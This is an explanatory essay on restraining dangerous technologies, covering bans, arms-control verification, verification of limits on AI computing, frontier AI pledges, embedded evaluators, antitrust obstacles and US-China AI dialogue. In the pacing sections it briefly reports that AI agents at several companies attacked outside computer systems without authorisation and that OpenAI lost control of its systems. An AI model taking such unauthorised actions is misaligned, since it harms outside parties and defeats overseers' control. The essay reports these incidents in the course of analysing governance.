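Sandberg reviewed a longer list of bans, from margarine to online gambling, and found that a ban is more likely to work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, if few people want it, and if one authority can set and enforce the rules. Bans tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, if they have strong reasons to want it, and if many regulators or developers are involved.

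| Attempt | Large, visible infrastructure | Little demand | Single point of decision | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | At first no, then yes | No, but few producers | Yes |
| Greenhouse gases | Partly | No | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | In most countries | No, but few suppliers | Mostly |
| Biological weapons | No | In most countries | No | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | Nearly, among a few laboratories and funders | Briefly |
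| Blinding lasers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Encryption | No | No | Only inside the United States | No |

Low demand seems to matter most. Blinding lasers and human cloning don't require giant factories, and no single authority oversees them, yet the bans have held because few people want either. So neither is an encouraging precedent for restraining a technology that companies and armies badly want. Visible infrastructure isn't enough by itself, since coal-fired power stations are easy to see and efforts to restrict them have still fallen short.

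Sandberg drew his conditions partly from five of these cases, so only the ozone, climate and recombinant DNA cases provide a separate test of them. The climate case fits the conditions well. The ozone case suggests that demand can change, because chemical companies developed substitutes and then had less reason to defend the old products. Funding a substitute may therefore be one of the better ways to prepare for a ban. The pause on recombinant DNA held despite strong scientific interest, but it was short and the scientists expected to resume their work.

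Sandberg also notes that bans affect researchers and companies more than criminals, because researchers want funding and prestige and companies fear lawsuits. A ban can therefore be useful if the dangerous step requires a large legitimate organisation, but otherwise it may stop only the more careful people. Drug laws, for example, greatly reduced research into the uses of banned drugs, while criminals continued to invent new drugs.

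### Whether imperfect restraint is worth having

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that hostile aims needn't prevent an arms control agreement, because a country that can detect cheating quickly doesn't have to trust its rival. By contrast, Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States is trying to preserve.

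The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gives some support to both. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while they were still enemies. But its inspections ended in 2001, the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

Nielsen's comparison of bans to locks suggests that a treaty can be valuable even if it lasts only three decades. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint has been more common than people assume. Weapons that were never built leave little trace, so they are easy to overlook, but it is also hard to prove that restraint was the reason nobody built them.

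An agreement to restrain a dangerous technology can remove more than half the danger even if it will probably fail. Suppose the technology is available now and carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until a defence arrives in ten years. Without an agreement, the total risk is 9.6 percent. If countries agree to refrain, but the agreement has a 10 percent chance of collapsing at the start of each year, including the first, it has only a 35 percent chance of lasting the decade. It still cuts the total risk to about 4 percent.

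The calculation depends on people using the time the agreement gives them. If no defence is coming, the agreement mostly postpones the risk. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research used the time to write their safety guidelines, which they later relaxed as the accidents they feared didn't happen. The calculation also assumes that nobody cheats. The Biological Weapons Convention may have reduced the number of countries with such weapons, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

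### Checking limits on AI computing

Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail because both obstacles they identify apply. Military and civilian systems look alike, and countries will use AI so widely that inspecting it could expose almost anything. They suggest restricting what countries do with AI instead of what they possess, but other countries could then respond only after the harm had occurred.

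Other researchers propose limiting computing power. The largest AI systems need many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Such chips and data centres are easier to find than a computer program. This approach borrows from nuclear non-proliferation, which controls bomb material more than knowledge.

Inspectors would first have to locate the chips by combining manufacturers' sales records with visits to data centres. Then they would have to find out what the chips are being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the system they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could rerun short stretches of the training to check whether the record matched the snapshots.

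Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden project. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one of the 1,000 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. This works only for chips they know about, so they would miss a secret data centre.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. Independent checks are valuable because a violator has to evade all of them. If three such checks each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be about 88 percent. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the necessary devices.

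Transparency conflicts with security here too, because a snapshot of an AI system could be worth billions to a rival. One possible solution is to have a sealed computer that both sides trust examine the snapshot and report only whether it shows a violation. The computer would resemble the missile sensor, which only had to recognise a type of missile, but it would have to resist two governments trying to deceive it or steal from it.

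Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that a country may have no comparable reason to hold back in an AI race if it thinks winning would give it a lasting monopoly, however good the inspections are.

AI computing meets Sandberg's condition of visible infrastructure, but not those of low demand and a single point of decision. The infrastructure may also become harder to monitor. Nielsen observes that small teams with limited resources can often build systems that outperform the most advanced ones from a few years earlier. Suppose a dangerous capability now needs 16,000 chips and the number halves each year. If inspectors can reliably find only sites with at least 2,000 chips, they could miss sites with this capability after three years. Countries could lower the limit as methods improved,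 but they would then have to inspect more universities and ordinary businesses, which have their own secrets to protect.

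## Pledges and agreements on frontier AI

Governments cannot yet verify limits on AI computing, so restraint among AI developers has rested mostly on promises. Since 2023, companies and governments have made a series of promises about frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. These have become more specific, and companies have kept some, but none sets an enforceable limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

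### Four early attempts

| Attempt | Request or promise | Who it bound | How outsiders could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (March 2023) | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Nobody; the signatories appealed to all AI laboratories | The letter called for a verifiable pause but gave no method | No leading developer announced one |
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Eight promises, including outside testing, better security and public reports on new models | Seven companies at first, later 16 | Mainly from what companies published | Uneven compliance |
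| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | Pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities | Anthropic | Mainly from Anthropic's own reports | Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Publish risk thresholds, and stop if a model's risks could not be kept below them | 16 companies at first, later 20 | From the published thresholds | 12 companies had published policies by March 2025 |

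The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and more than 30,000 people signed it. One of them, Elon Musk, founded the AI company xAI the same year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense then because the models could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, so safety researchers would have had little to study. But governments could have used the time to work out how to verify a later pause.

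The eight White House commitments were specific enough for researchers to grade. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best, with 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 companies scored zero.

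A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since it may have strong defences and good reasons not to describe them to thieves. But outsiders can't tell such a company from one that has done nothing, so rivals have no more reason to trust it. Even perfect compliance would not have slowed the race, because none of the eight commitments limited the pace of development.

The Seoul commitments came closer to setting a limit on AI development. Companies agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a dangerous model at all. But each company chose its own risk thresholds, judged whether it had reached them, and could change them later.

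Anthropic showed how easily a company can do that when it revised its policy in February 2026. Its promise to pause no longer applied if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, given how little one lab's restraint achieves in Gan's model. But the promise now excludes close races, which Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests are the most dangerous.

### A plan for slowing together

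In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said the world might need more time, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown.

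The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown, and most of them can't commit their employers to anything. The statement may matter more as a way for competitors to learn about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. If the companies are in an assurance game, such knowledge could make restraint easier.

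That summer, more than one company disclosed that its AI agents had attacked outside computer systems without authorisation, and these incidents helped prompt a more concrete proposal. On 12 September, Amodei set out three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: each company gives independent evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
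- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

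*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three leaders of rival laboratories, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed the proposal within nine hours. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. But Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model from the public would not address one of Amodei's main worries, that companies will use each new model internally to build the next.

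On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary and does not limit the pace of AI development. It therefore supports Amodei's first step but does not address the second.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began to carry out the first step within weeks. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

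Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, but it can ask METR to remove information in a few categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it considers the removal justified. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers, who do narrow reviews, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the arrangement plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but argues it falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. The two pledges were only 17 days apart, and a company that wants to do less can point to the weaker one.

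Access may achieve little if nobody acts on what the evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators also need enough resources and some influence over a company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove in public reports. Apollo is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so it has a stake in how companies arrange this work, but its proposal would make vague assurances harder to present as evidence.

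Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank supervisors work for a government that can penalise the bank, while METR's main power is to publish. METR used that power in November, when it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Rivals would need this kind of information to judge whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

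### Why competitors can't simply agree

The second step faces a legal obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, much like an agreement among carmakers to make fewer cars.

Courts automatically condemn some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, and a safety justification is then unlikely to help. They judge agreements that are part of a legitimate collaboration by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The legal risk therefore depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. Holland & Knight distinguish between a promise to slow down together and a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.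 The second is much safer legally, but it does not stop any company from racing.

In the 1970s, a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, claiming that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 and rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. An AI company would be making a similar argument if it defended a pacing agreement by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

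Existing antitrust safe harbours help only in part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures and can limit participants' damages. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research, such as a promise to delay work on capabilities. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies issued a policy statement reassuring companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for sharing information about AI dangers, but not necessarily for agreeing on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

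AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the idea had also reached the Senate. Antitrust officials are mostly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way for established companies to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it.

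Kanter may be right about sharing test results or warning one another of a security flaw, but his point doesn't settle whether rivals are allowed to agree to delay their next models. A law that imposed the same limit on each company would avoid that question, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves. A company also doesn't need its rivals' agreement to admit evaluators or delay its own work.

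### Companies that slowed down alone

Several companies have slowed down without waiting for an agreement. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed other development, as Holland & Knight describe. It had just lost control of its own systems, so it had a direct interest in stopping.

Anthropic's later delay is more surprising because the company said no incident had caused it. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not satisfactory by then. It used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But smaller research projects continued and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

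Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. However good the models become at research, this wait limits a chain in which each model helps build the next to about 26 models a year. Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, which would lower the limit to between four and six. But a company could still use its older models for the same research during the wait.

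The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. For now, the company is doing much less alone than Amodei wants everyone to do together. The race models would predict this gap, although a company might also start with a short wait to learn how to make the rule work.

These pauses are weak evidence about what a company would do if it were behind. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two leading developers, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader can sometimes gain by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. The delays were also short, and no outsider has measured how much risk they removed.

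### Turning the promises into law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a US law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
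- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit, perhaps a waiting period, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- Further rules would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei accepts that voluntary action is not enough, since "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if the others behaved well. On this view, safety is a weakest-effort good, so Anthropic can't provide it through its own restraint alone.

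A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which restricts the development process, such a limit would restrict the resulting system. It would require a reliable way to compare a system's intelligence with a person's, and a company might not discover that it had crossed the limit until after training the system. A regulator could check a waiting period more easily, but would need the company's internal records to see which models its researchers were using.

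Others consider pacing inadequate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a ban is mainly about what is achievable; otherwise, it is about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely.

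Mowshowitz also doubts that risk reports will constrain a company that wants to evade them. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with a California law and another for its own use. Mandatory testing won't constrain such a company either unless failing a test has consequences, so the government's proposed power to block a model matters more than the reports.

By early December 2026, a binding speed limit was still a proposal. Democrats were due to control both houses of Congress from January, and their Senate leadership had promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

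### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Some critics see these proposals as a way for successful companies to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their proposals would otherwise look like an attempt to write the rules in their own favour. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

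Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which no law required at the time, is partial evidence against Sacks's criticism. In his second essay, Amodei also asks that federal rules let states go further in most areas and that compliance not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only to shield itself would probably ask for the opposite. But sincere proposals can still favour large companies. Anthropic can move more than a hundred people into safety work, which is more than a small competitor may employ in total.

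How much pacing helps the leading companies depends on its form. A private agreement among the largest companies could easily harm smaller ones, because the participants would choose the standards and might share commercial information. A waiting period that applied only to models significantly more capable than existing ones would mostly restrain the leaders, and companies behind them could use the time to catch up. The critics' case is therefore stronger against the antitrust exemption than against a public waiting period for the most advanced models.

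### The lead over China

A limit that lets smaller American companies catch up could also help Chinese companies catch up. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they are eight months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead would last 16 months. If export controls on chips also slowed the Chinese companies to three-quarters of their previous speed, the lead would last 32 months.

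This is why Amodei combines pacing with strict controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres. He also wants American companies to protect their model weights better and to stop rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions in any case. However, nobody has a precise measure of the lead, and it may differ between published and secret models.

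The controls give American companies time to slow down, but they may also make the third step harder by reducing China's willingness to slow down with them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A Chinese official who believed this would see a proposal for joint restraint as part of the competition.

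In late September, the US and Chinese governments nevertheless announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese wrote "AI". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

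Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI was meant to prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese state news agency's account is more general, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

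Neither country could easily check such a promise, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. The promise also covers only how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop it. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). The incident channel requires much less of either government. It could keep one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack, without either having to slow down or reveal what its systems can do.
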